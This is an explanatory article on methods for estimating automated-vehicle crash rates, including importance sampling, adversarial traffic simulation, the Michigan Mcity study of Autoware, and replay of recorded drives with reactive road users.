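Their data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, which recorded the everyday driving of 2,842 vehicles in Ann Arbor. Cameras on 98 of the cars measured the distance to other vehicles and the position of the lane markings. The team found 403,581 lane changes in front of these cars. It built its model from the about 174,000 in which the vehicle moving in was slower than the car behind.

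The team described each cut-in by three values at the moment the other vehicle crosses the marking: its speed, the gap, and the time to collision. Small gaps and short times are dangerous, so the team used their reciprocals, which puts the dangerous cut-ins in the upper tail of each distribution. A Pareto distribution, in which the probability of extreme values falls slowly, fitted the reciprocal of the gap. An exponential distribution fitted the reciprocal of the time to collision about as well as a Pareto did, and the team chose it because it was simpler. The mean of this exponential falls as speed rises.

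The simulation draws the gap and the time to collision independently, which was reasonable because the gap had very little effect on the time to collision in these recordings.

The car under test was a set of equations. Its cruise control is designed to stay two seconds behind the vehicle in front. Its emergency brake, modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60, comes on when the time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed. The equations leave out errors in reading camera images, and the team warned that even the brake model might not represent the production system well, so the resulting crash rates apply only to the simulated car and not to any car on sale.

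Cross-entropy produced different distributions for different events. For conflicts, which Zhao and colleagues defined by the distance between the vehicles, it mainly shortened the gaps. For crashes, it mainly shortened the time to collision, which triggers the emergency brake. The team also ran plain simulations as a check, and the conflict rate estimates from both methods converged on the same value.

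| Event | Equivalent naturalistic miles | Simulated miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

The claim that the method is 2,000 to 20,000 times faster comes from these ratios. The team calculated the miles in the first column by counting how many plain simulated cut-ins it took to get within 20% of the true rate with 80% confidence, then multiplying by 7.64 miles, the average distance between closing cut-ins in the recordings. The second column includes only the distance covered during the accelerated cut-ins, which last at most eight seconds each. Part of the speedup therefore comes from leaving out the driving between cut-ins, which any scenario test does.

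For conflicts, importance sampling reduced the number of runs from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the reduction, a factor of about 170, comes from skipping the uneventful miles. For crashes, plain simulation needed about 6.2 million cut-ins. If an accelerated run covers about 160 metres (eight seconds at 20 metres per second), then 4,020 miles is about 40,000 runs, and importance sampling reduced the number of runs by a factor of roughly 150.

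The ratio also applies to only one manoeuvre, the cut-in. A car that drove 47 million miles on real roads would also meet pedestrians, junctions and ice. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016), from the same group, covered car-following and reported tests 300 to 100,000 times shorter. Later work, such as *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), applies the weighting to traffic with many vehicles.

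All these tests take place in simulation. In principle, a developer could also oversample dangerous encounters on real roads by choosing demanding routes and weighting the results. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, found no published attempt and called the idea hypothetical. So many things vary along a route that it is hard to write down either the naturalistic distribution or a suitable sampling distribution.

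### When a few weights dominate

Importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, but Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that it can also give an infinite variance. The problem arises when the test rarely draws encounters that account for much of the real risk. In the one-in-a-million example, if the engineers make the encounters too dangerous by drawing *X* from a bell curve centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 1, practically every run crashes. But 63% of real crashes have *X* between 13.8 and 14.8, and this curve produces a value that low only about once in ten million runs.

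Most tests of 1,850 runs would then give an estimate of about a tenth of the true probability or less. If one run landed at 14.3, its weight would be about 17.5, and the estimate would jump to nearly 1%, over 9,000 times too high. The method is still unbiased because the rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but this doesn't help a developer who runs the test only once.

The danger grows with the number of random choices in an encounter. The cut-in model draws the other driver's behaviour once, at the lane change. In car-following, the lead vehicle may speed up or brake at every moment, and the encounter's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. With 15 steps, each with a weight between 1/2 and 2, the product can be anything from 1/32,768 to 32,768. Delecki and colleagues note that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions. Botev and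 Kroese (2008) reported a consensus that large problems are better solved without such weights.

Delecki and colleagues still use importance weights, but let the sampling distribution at each step depend on what has happened so far. The test can then make the lead vehicle more likely to brake hard when the gap is already small, and leave its behaviour unchanged otherwise. In four simulated systems, this method estimated failure probabilities more accurately than plain simulation or existing importance sampling methods.

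### Missing a whole kind of failure

Engineers can spot very uneven weights, such as when one run supplies a third of the total, but a more dangerous mistake leaves no visible sign. Suppose a sensor's error in judging distance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the error reaches +4, the car brakes too late and hits the vehicle in front. If it reaches −3.6, the car brakes for no reason and the vehicle behind hits it. Together, these crashes happen about 19 times in 100,000, and five-sixths of them are of the second kind.

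An engineer who knows only about late braking might centre the sampling distribution on +4. About half of the runs would crash, and after 450 runs the computed standard error would be about 10%. But the estimate would be close to 3 in 100,000, a sixth of the true figure. A run with an error of −3.6 or lower would occur only about once in 70 trillion. The estimate is still unbiased in theory because such a run would have a weight of at least 5 billion.

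In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this result. They also showed that automatic searches can fail in the same way. In a test problem with two separate failure regions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one of them. Its estimates were about 50% too low, even though the computed relative error was mostly below 5%. With two bell curves, the method performed well.

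*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a case in which a failure mode is so rare that missing it does no harm. But a developer who has missed a mode cannot tell from the test results whether that mode is harmless.

### Mixtures and conservative bounds

The usual remedy is to sample from a mixture, with one component for each known way of crashing. In the sensor example, half of the runs could come from a bell curve centred on +4 and half from one centred on −3.6. This works well if the testers know how many components to include.

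Engineers can also include the naturalistic distribution *f* as one component of *q*, a method that Hesterberg (1995) called a defensive mixture in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*. If a tenth of the runs come from *f*, then *q* is never less than *f*/10, so no weight can exceed 10. This prevents the enormous weights but does little to find a missed failure mode. In the sensor example, the first unnecessary braking crash would still take about 6,300 draws from *f* on average, the same as in plain simulation.

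Recent work has focused on building mixtures with less guesswork. In *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) combine a light-tailed component with a heavy-tailed one, so that the search keeps exploring far from the cases already found. Their method also chooses the number of components without manual tuning. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture over several rounds, which gave accurate estimates of failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000. Other work addresses the error estimate. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs, not only in the limit.

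Deep-PrAE, a more cautious method from Arief and colleagues, calculates an upper bound on *p* instead of estimating *p* itself. It assumes that if the car crashes in one encounter, it also crashes in any encounter that is at least as extreme in every respect. So if a run ends safely, every encounter milder in all respects is safe too.

Engineers simulate a first batch of encounters and mark as safe any encounter milder than one the car survived. They treat the rest as crashes, though the car would survive many of them. A neural network then smooths the boundary of this crash region in a way that can only enlarge it. An optimisation program finds the most probable point in each part of the region, and the engineers sample from a mixture of bell curves centred on those points. Because the region contains every real crash, the result is an upper bound on *p*, apart from sampling error.

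In one experiment, a simulated car followed another for 60 seconds while the lead car's acceleration changed at random every four seconds. Arief and colleagues could use 1,000 runs, which took about 400 seconds in total, to check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million. Plain simulation would have taken 3.7 months.

The bound is valid only if the assumption behind it holds. A fault that appears only at gaps between 4.2 and 4.6 metres would violate that assumption, because the car would crash at 4.4 metres but cope at 4. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that they can give no guarantee in such cases. Software with separate modes for different situations could easily have faults like this, so a developer would need an independent reason to think the assumption holds.

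### Subset simulation and extreme value theory

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, avoids both the weights and the choice of *q*. It breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) expresses the failure probability as a product of conditional probabilities, each large enough to estimate by plain simulation.

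The one-in-a-million example splits into six steps, because 0.1⁶ is one in a million. A tenth of ordinary encounters have *X* above 2.3, a tenth of those have *X* above 4.6, and so on up to 13.8. After each step the engineers keep the most dangerous tenth of the runs and make small random changes to them until they have a full set again. They reject any change that makes the encounter too mild, and accept the rest in a way that preserves the natural proportions. If the runs were independent, a 10% standard error would require about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,000 in all. A well-chosen *q* needs only 1,850 runs, but ordinary sampling needs 100 million.

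*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applied a version of this to driving software. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods, said they already use similar techniques, but scenarios with many parameters are still difficult. The method can also miss a failure mode if all the survivors of an early step lie in one region. Arief and colleagues found that its estimates were 30% to 40% too low in the test problem with two failure regions.

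Extreme value theory starts from near misses and can use recordings of real traffic. Suppose that in 100,000 cut-ins the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds 1,000 times, below 1 second 100 times, and below half a second 10 times. If the pattern continues, about one cut-in will reach zero, which is a crash. In practice, analysts fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves for the tails of distributions, and use it to estimate the probability of a crash. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) notes that the method needs no crash records.

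Researchers have begun to extrapolate from near misses to crashes using data from automated cars' own sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The method assumes that crashes are slightly more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a driver who brakes a little late, but less so for an ADS that fails to detect a pedestrian, because there may be no record of near misses before the crash. Betschinske and colleagues rated the threats to the method's validity from slight to serious, depending on how analysts apply it.

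### Adversarial search

Developers often want to find failures to fix them, whether or not they know the failure rate. The Stanford AI Lab separates three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating the probability of failure. Adversarial search is useful for the first two. Like the PEGASUS search of parameter ranges, it uses earlier runs to steer later ones towards a crash, and it doesn't have to track how often such encounters occur.

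Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, whereas most earlier demonstrations had used simple academic models. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of its position. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations that Arief and colleagues had used for their simulated car, crashed in 40.1% of plain runs under these conditions. The commercial software did not crash in 2,000 runs. By the rule of three, this rules out only a failure probability above 0.15%.

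Adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error which position errors cause a collision, made the truck crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the errors that bring the truck closest to a crash. It produced collisions in 3.1% of 300 runs, or nine in all. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner.

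Neither percentage is a crash rate, because each depends on how strongly the search favored failures. Even weighting the results would not give a rate for real roads, because the position errors came from an assumed limit on sensor behavior, not from sensor measurements. The higher percentage also does not show which method is better. Adaptive stress testing used about 2 cents of computing per failure, compared with 52 cents for the diffusion method, but the failures it found tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method found more varied failures, which resulted from errors that were much more likely to occur.

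Failures found in this way can still help with estimation. They show where to place the components of a mixture, and Deep-PrAE can take its first batch of encounters from any search method. But if the search keeps returning to one pattern of failure, an ordinary mixture built from its results would miss the same failures the search missed.

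## Does the method work for whole traffic environments?

A cut-in lasts a few seconds and involves one other driver, but on a trip across town a car meets hundreds of road users, each making repeated choices. The weights are already uneven enough to cause problems in tests of car-following, and they become far more uneven on such a trip because they multiply over many drivers as well as many moments.

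A lower bound in Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, shows how quickly this gets out of hand. Let *D* be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal sampling distribution and the one the engineers use. The variance of a single run, as a fraction of *p*², is then at least

e^*D* − 1.

The divergence adds up over choices, so it grows in proportion to the number of vehicles times the number of time steps. The variance therefore grows exponentially with that product.

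Suppose each driver makes one choice a second and each choice adds 0.1 to *D*. One driver makes ten choices in ten seconds, so *D* is 1, and a 10% standard error takes at least 100 × (e − 1), or about 172, runs. Eight drivers make 480 choices in a minute, so *D* is 48, and the same precision takes at least 7 × 10²² runs. Plain simulation would need far fewer, because the number depends on how rare crashes are, not on how many vehicles are on the road.

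Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore combined the two methods. They altered only the few choices that might cause a crash and left the rest at their natural probabilities, which gives each of those a weight of exactly 1. This suits traffic because most crashes involve very few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, about 91.5% of fatal road-crash injuries occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles. The method speeds up testing less if engineers alter the wrong choices, because the other factors that determine whether the cars crash then add variance.

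### Three steps from 2018 to 2023

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) simulated six cars on about 2 km of motorway in Emeryville, California. Neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers controlled five of them. At the start of each run, the simulator drew the cars' positions, directions and speeds, along with 404 numbers that determined how the five drivers behaved throughout the run. The team avoided multiplying weights over time by varying the drivers' general style in this way rather than their individual moves.

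That still left about 500 random values. To keep the weights stable, the team limited its cross-entropy search to shifting the average of each of the 404 numbers by at most 0.01. The search produced traffic that boxed in the car under test, with the cars behind it driving about 20% faster. Dangerous events, defined by a very short time to collision, became 2 to 20 times as common as in plain simulation.

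Weighted runs were sometimes only modestly more precise than plain ones. For the rarest events in one experiment, 100,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of about 20 per million with a standard error of 9, compared with 14 for the same number of plain runs. O'Kelly and colleagues also reported a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real driving, but much of that comes from a simulator that runs up to 30 times faster than real time. They left methods that cope better with many dimensions to future work.

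In a 2021 study, Feng, Yan and colleagues simulated motorway traffic in which each driver chooses among 33 manoeuvres every second (a lane change to either side, or one of 31 rates of acceleration). The probabilities of these choices come from recordings made around Ann Arbor. At most one vehicle at a time departs from those probabilities to challenge the car under test. The team called this a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment.

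The team tested two simulated cars, one driven by standard equations and one by a trained network. The method needed about 500 times fewer runs than plain simulation for the first and about 6,000 times fewer for the second, although it altered less than 2% of the manoeuvres around them. The second car crashed about once every 5 miles in the adversarial traffic, which the weighting converted to one crash per 1.54 million miles. The team also ran the plain simulation, and the two methods agreed on the rates of all five crash types, within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weighting was right, though only for motorway traffic without pedestrians or perception errors.

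Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when and how the other vehicles should drive dangerously. Such a network learns slowly from ordinary traffic because hardly any moment in it could lead to a crash, so the team removed the harmless moments from the training data. They trained the network to minimise the variance of the crash estimate rather than to cause as many crashes as possible.

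They reported that testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in natural traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports a 99.99% reduction in test miles, or a factor of 10,000. It also describes trials on two Michigan test tracks in which real cars drove among virtual ones.

The growth in speed-up from 20 to 100,000 times overstates the progress, because speed-ups are larger for rarer events. O'Kelly and colleagues' rarest event occurred once or twice in 100,000 runs of plain simulation. In the 2021 study, the second car crashed in natural traffic in fewer than two of every 10 million runs, so the plain simulation used for comparison was much slower.

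### The simulated town

In October 2026, Henry Liu, Tinghan Wang and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a two-part study that applied the method to city driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* describes the method, and Part II gives the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS. As a Level 4 system, Autoware doesn't rely on a person to take over within its ODD, which in this study was city streets with a 30 mph limit, in daylight and without rain.

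The simulated town is a copy of Mcity, the university's test ground in Ann Arbor. It has six junctions with traffic lights, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. Ordinary driving there follows models built from recorded traffic. Recordings contain too few crashes to show how people cause them, so the team added a model of human error.

At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The driver may then cut in on that vehicle if it is alongside, or pull out in front of it at a roundabout. To set the probabilities, the team started from a US survey of crash causes, which attributed 41% of crashes to recognition failures, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep.

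They then adjusted these probabilities to fit crash statistics. A program multiplied each error type's probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, chosen to bring the simulated frequency of each crash type as close as possible to the real one. They reran the simulation with the new values and repeated the adjustment until the results settled.

The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data for 2016 to 2021. This close agreement shows mainly that the tuning worked, because Liu and colleagues had tuned the drivers' errors to crash data, though they say it confirms the simulation's fidelity. A model can produce the right number of crashes for the wrong reasons, and an automated driving system that reacts differently from a person might then meet too many dangers or too few. The team's comparison of the mix of crash types with Ann Arbor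 data has the same weakness. They had no real data to check the simulation's traffic density, speeds or waits at traffic lights.

### Choosing and weighting one adversary

At each step, the program identifies the nearby vehicle that poses the greatest threat. It multiplies the natural probability of each manoeuvre a vehicle might make by the chance that the manoeuvre would lead to a crash, then adds up the products to get the vehicle's criticality. The program then makes the vehicle with the highest criticality more likely to do something dangerous and leaves the behaviour of the others unchanged.

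Suppose a driver in the next lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and a cut-in would cause a crash one time in five. That driver's criticality is the product, 0.00002. A driver ahead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of braking hard, but that would cause a crash only one time in 100, so the criticality is 0.00001. The program therefore picks the driver in the next lane. If it makes the cut-in happen half the time, a run with the cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a run without it has a weight of 0.9999/0.5, or about 2.

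The weights still multiply, but only over the critical moments. A lap with ten such moments and no dangerous manoeuvre would have a weight of about 1,000. Long trips through busy traffic therefore remain harder to test than short ones.

It is unclear how strongly the Michigan test favoured dangerous manoeuvres. Part I describes a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, but its printed formula multiplies the dangerous part by 3,000, so the probabilities cannot add up to 1. Part I cites the 2021 study for this setting, but that study tried natural shares of 0.1 to 0.5.

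The calculation also requires the chance that a manoeuvre will cause a crash, which nobody knows for an unfamiliar ADS. Liu and colleagues substituted a model of a human driver, which directs the test towards situations that are dangerous for people. If Autoware has a weakness that people don't share, the test will expose it only about as often as natural traffic would. Each resulting crash would count at nearly full weight, so one or two could change the estimate a great deal.

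### Autoware's results

Before the traffic simulation, the team gave Autoware a test modelled on the human driving test. It covered 14 basic skills, which the team called behavioural competencies, in 783 cases of low, medium and high difficulty. The team left out cases that were trivial or physically impossible to survive. They ran each case three times, and Autoware failed a competency if it had a single collision.

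It failed eight and passed the other six: responding to a cut-in, following another car, responding to a car drifting over from a lane going the same way, stopping for a pedestrian on a crossing, passing a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane, and obeying a traffic light. It was often too cautious in the six it passed, and it overreacted to cut-ins in 81% of runs.

| Competency failed | Runs that ended in a collision |
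|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out away from a crossing | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 56% |
| Another vehicle enters the roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Entering a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right into the car's path | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

A pass is harder to interpret than a fail. The team designed the tests to give 95% confidence, but the calculation assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. A fault that appears only in a narrow range of positions would violate that assumption, as it would the monotonic assumption behind Deep-PrAE.

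In the traffic simulation, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route through the town, which took around 936 hours on cloud servers. A lap ended early if Autoware crashed. After weighting, Autoware's crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles.

The gap is so large that most doubts about the human figure would not change the conclusion. For instance, crash records miss many minor collisions, while the simulation counted even impacts below 5 mph, but that could hardly account for a factor of 1,000. The traffic model would have to be enormously wrong for Autoware to be as safe as a human driver on these roads.

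The crash rate is less informative about a complete car, because the team bypassed Autoware's perception software. The simulator gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users, so it didn't have to detect them from camera images or laser scans. The crashes therefore came from its planning and control. A real car would also crash because it failed to detect something, so the full rate is probably higher. O'Kelly and colleagues had tested a driving network on simulated camera images eight years earlier, though with only five other cars.

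Autoware was also statistically easy to test because it crashed so often. At its crash rate, plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, enough to estimate the rate with a 10% standard error. Producing as many crashes with a car as safe as a human driver would take about 33 million miles. The result shows that the method can identify a very unsafe system, but a regulator would more often need to judge one whose crash rate is close to the human rate. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

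### Three failures found in traffic

Liu and colleagues argue that continuous traffic also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for, and give three examples.

In the first, Autoware is on a small roundabout when an entering car edges slightly into its way. Autoware plans a new path around the car, but an error occurs and it stops and does not move again. This happens only when the two cars are in a particular relative position, so a test with a handful of preset positions would probably miss it. The team reported the fault and Autoware's developers fixed it. This is the best evidence for the claim, though the car got stuck instead of crashing.

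The second example also takes place on a roundabout. Autoware has right of way and doesn't slow down for an aggressive driver who is about to enter. It reacts only once the other car is in its path, which caused several crashes. But the competency test had already included a vehicle entering the roundabout, and Autoware had collided in 46% of those runs, so a simple scenario library would have exposed the same weakness.

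In the third, Autoware has a green light to turn left but stops in the middle of the junction because it predicts that a car on the crossing road will drive through a red light. The software that predicts other vehicles' movements doesn't take traffic lights into account. Autoware's manual already listed this limitation, but the testers had not used the manual, so they found the problem independently.

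One of the three is clearly a failure that the developers had missed and that ordinary scenario tests would struggle to find. It arose from an unusual combination of familiar elements. The simulation could not have produced a kind of event that its traffic model lacks, so it remains unclear how far such tests can uncover unforeseen problems.

### A Tesla and a Lincoln on the track

The team also tested two real cars at Mcity, mainly to show that the tests work outside a simulator. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving was tested on two of the 14 competencies, which were responding to a vehicle turning left across its path and to a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing. A dummy car and a dummy child moved on low robotic platforms that the Tesla could safely drive over. The testers had no access to the Tesla's software, so the car had to detect the dummies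 with its own sensors.

The Tesla passed all ten cases, five of each kind. Autoware had failed both competencies in simulation, but the comparison is loose because the speeds and conditions differed. If the cases had been random draws, ten passes would rule out only a failure rate above about 26%.

A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove the traffic test among virtual vehicles on an otherwise empty track. The team again gave the software the exact positions of those vehicles. The Lincoln had various virtual crashes over several laps, including one in which another car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The laps added real brakes, steering and tyres to the test, but they could not check the traffic model because the other drivers came from the same simulation. The team did not calculate a crash rate from the laps.

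### Learned adversarial traffic in 2026

Much of the newer work uses generative models, trained on recorded traffic, to produce realistic paths for other vehicles, and steers those paths towards a collision. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, describes the central difficulty as finding situations that expose failures but are still physically plausible and possible in real traffic. Such a situation may still be extremely rare, and estimating a crash rate requires knowing how often it occurs.

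*CrashDiffuser* (2026) shows how real-world frequencies get lost. Each time the adversarial vehicle replans, the program generates 20 possible paths, already biased towards a collision, and picks the one that brings the vehicle closest to the car under test. This causes crashes efficiently, but, as in the searches for failures in the commercial truck's software, the share of runs that crash does not measure how often the car would crash in real traffic.

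Making the crashes more realistic doesn't solve this. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to guide the adversary. An emergency response appeared in 22% of its simulated crashes, compared with 32% of real crashes and 12% of those simulated without the crash records. The records make simulated crashes unfold more like real ones, but that doesn't show how many miles pass between crashes.

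Some of these papers report a "crash rate", but not per mile. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which uses adversarial traffic to train driving software, reports crashes in roughly 15% to 19% of scenarios in one set of tests. These rates are useful for comparing training methods on the same scenarios but, like the PEGASUS results, they don't translate into crashes per mile.

Another approach is to check whether the ADS could have avoided the crash. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reruns each crash with the adversary on the same path and a model of a careful, competent driver in place of the ADS. If the model avoids the collision, the paper attributes the crash to the ADS. By this standard, the ADS was responsible for 88.7% of the crashes that the paper's method generated in city traffic and 7.3%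 of those from an older generator, STRIVE, so most of STRIVE's crashes were poor evidence of a fault in the software.

The answer depends on the model of the careful driver. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and on roundabouts the main model's figure fell to 57.5%, partly because it can only brake, not steer around a threat. Xiao and colleagues argue that reporting such disagreements is more informative than combining all collisions into one failure rate. That is reasonable for developers who want to know what to fix, but it doesn't help a regulator compare a fleet with human drivers, whose crash statistics also include unavoidable collisions.

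In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the mathematics of importance sampling. They penalise adversarial traffic according to its Kullback–Leibler divergence from ordinary traffic, so the search favours crashes that need only a small departure from normal driving. The method found 9% more collision failures than the best competing method on one set of recorded traffic and 21% more on another. They used these failures to retrain the driving software.

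The penalty limits the distortion but doesn't correct for it. To get a crash rate, engineers would still have to weight each crash. With several vehicles under adversarial control for many seconds, they would again have to multiply a long series of weights.

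## What can be learned by replaying recorded drives in simulation?

The simulated town in Michigan is only as realistic as its traffic model. A recorded drive has the advantage of real traffic. In resimulation, engineers replay the drive to try to find out what new software would have done in that traffic.

### From a recording to a rerun

A test car logs its sensor data, position, speed and acceleration, and any moment when the human operator takes over. To rerun part of a drive, engineers put a simulated car in the same place at the same speed, feed the logged sensor data to the new software, and note how it tries to steer and brake. The simulation can then continue in three ways.

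| Kind of replay | Car under test | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop | Keeps to the recorded path, whatever the software commands | Keep to their recorded paths |
| Closed loop with recorded traffic | Moves as the software commands | Keep to their recorded paths |
| Closed loop with reactive traffic | Moves as the software commands | Respond to the car according to a model |

Open-loop replay works well for testing perception. The simulated car is always where the real one was, so the logged images are what its cameras would record. Engineers can therefore check whether the new software detects a pedestrian sooner than the old version did.

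Open-loop replay is a poor test of driving decisions. The usual measure is the distance between the path the software plans and the path the recorded driver took. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that this often penalises good alternatives. It also hides errors that build up. Software that steers 10 centimetres too far left every second looks nearly perfect in open loop, because the car goes back to the recorded path each time. In closed loop, where the car follows the software's plan, it is a metre off after ten seconds if nothing corrects the error.

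*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Bosch, compared published open-loop and closed-loop results for the same driving systems. Across seven systems, distance from the human path did not reliably predict closed-loop scores. The system that came closest to the human path had the second-worst closed-loop score.

A newer measure checks whether a planned four-second path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. Its rankings of eight systems agreed much better with the closed-loop rankings, with a correlation of 0.90. The system with the best collision score still dropped from third place to fifth in closed loop, because that test penalises slow driving. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as good driving. The closed-loop scores also come from a simulator.

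Once the car leaves the recorded path in closed-loop replay, the logged camera images show the road from the wrong position, so the simulator has to generate new ones. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same software got different results depending on how the simulator drew the other cars.

### The driver behind who doesn't brake

Suppose a test car was travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The old software drove on, and so did the driver behind. In the rerun, the new software brakes at 4 metres per second squared for a pedestrian near the kerb. The car behind keeps to its recording, so after *t* seconds the gap is

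20 − ½ × 4 × *t*²,

which reaches zero after √10, or about 3.2 seconds. The simulation shows a rear-end crash at a closing speed of 46 km/h.

A real driver would probably have braked. A driver braking as hard as the test car would have avoided the crash by starting within 1.3 seconds, and one braking at 8 metres per second squared could have waited 2.3 seconds. A driver who looked at a phone for three seconds would have hit the car. The recording cannot show which of these would have happened.

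Replay can also hide a crash. If a driver slowed down to let the old software merge, that driver will slow down in every rerun, even if the new software merges later and more abruptly.

A simulation "quickly diverges" from the log when the software acts differently, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, a widely used set of recorded drives. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, calls plain replay insufficient in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

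### Simulated road users that react

The usual fix is to let a model control the other road users. In nuPlan, simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of equations that some importance-sampling studies used for the car under test. Each simulated driver starts with the recorded position and speed, then adjusts to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording because their behaviour is harder to model. In the example above, a simulated driver would brake for the test car, but the model would not reproduce the distraction of looking at a phone.

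Other models learn from recordings. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023) describes a public competition to build simulated road users that could respond to anything the car under test might do, but entries were scored by how closely they resembled recorded traffic.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, criticise this scoring because one model controls both the car under test and the traffic around it, so it can coordinate them to avoid collisions. In a real test, the car's own software controls it independently of the traffic. They instead propose a benchmark of 2,636 short scenarios from nuPlan in which the car plausibly departs from the recording, for instance by changing lanes or turning the other way. When the other road users followed their recordings, the car collided with at least one of them in 83% of the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues had picked cases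 that required a reaction, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary replay goes wrong.

Simulated road users can also learn by driving among copies of themselves. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that this usually worked, but something went wrong in 862 of 10,000 scenarios, even without pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. It was also unclear how closely the simulated road users drove like humans, because they had been rewarded for driving well, not for driving like humans.

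All these models assume that people would respond to the new software as they responded to what happened in the recordings. The assumption is fairly safe when a driver has to brake a little earlier than in the recording, but much weaker when the new software does something that the recorded drivers never saw.

Some researchers therefore prefer plain replay for tests. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its software among reactive road users but tests it among recorded ones, because otherwise the result would depend on the traffic model's accuracy as well as the software's performance. Replayed tests are easy to repeat and compare, but they can still be wrong in the same way every time, as with the driver who never brakes. A sensible compromise is to replay the recording first and bring in a model of human reactions only where the paths conflict.

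### If the operator had not taken over

Waymo used this compromise to examine what its software would have done if a test car's operator had not taken over to avoid danger. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated the seconds after such takeovers for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019.

Each simulation began at the takeover. The software received the car's position, speed and sensor data and kept driving for a few seconds. The team then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, the team replaced that person's recorded movements with a model of human collision avoidance, which braked or swerved after a delay that depended on the situation, and checked again for contact.

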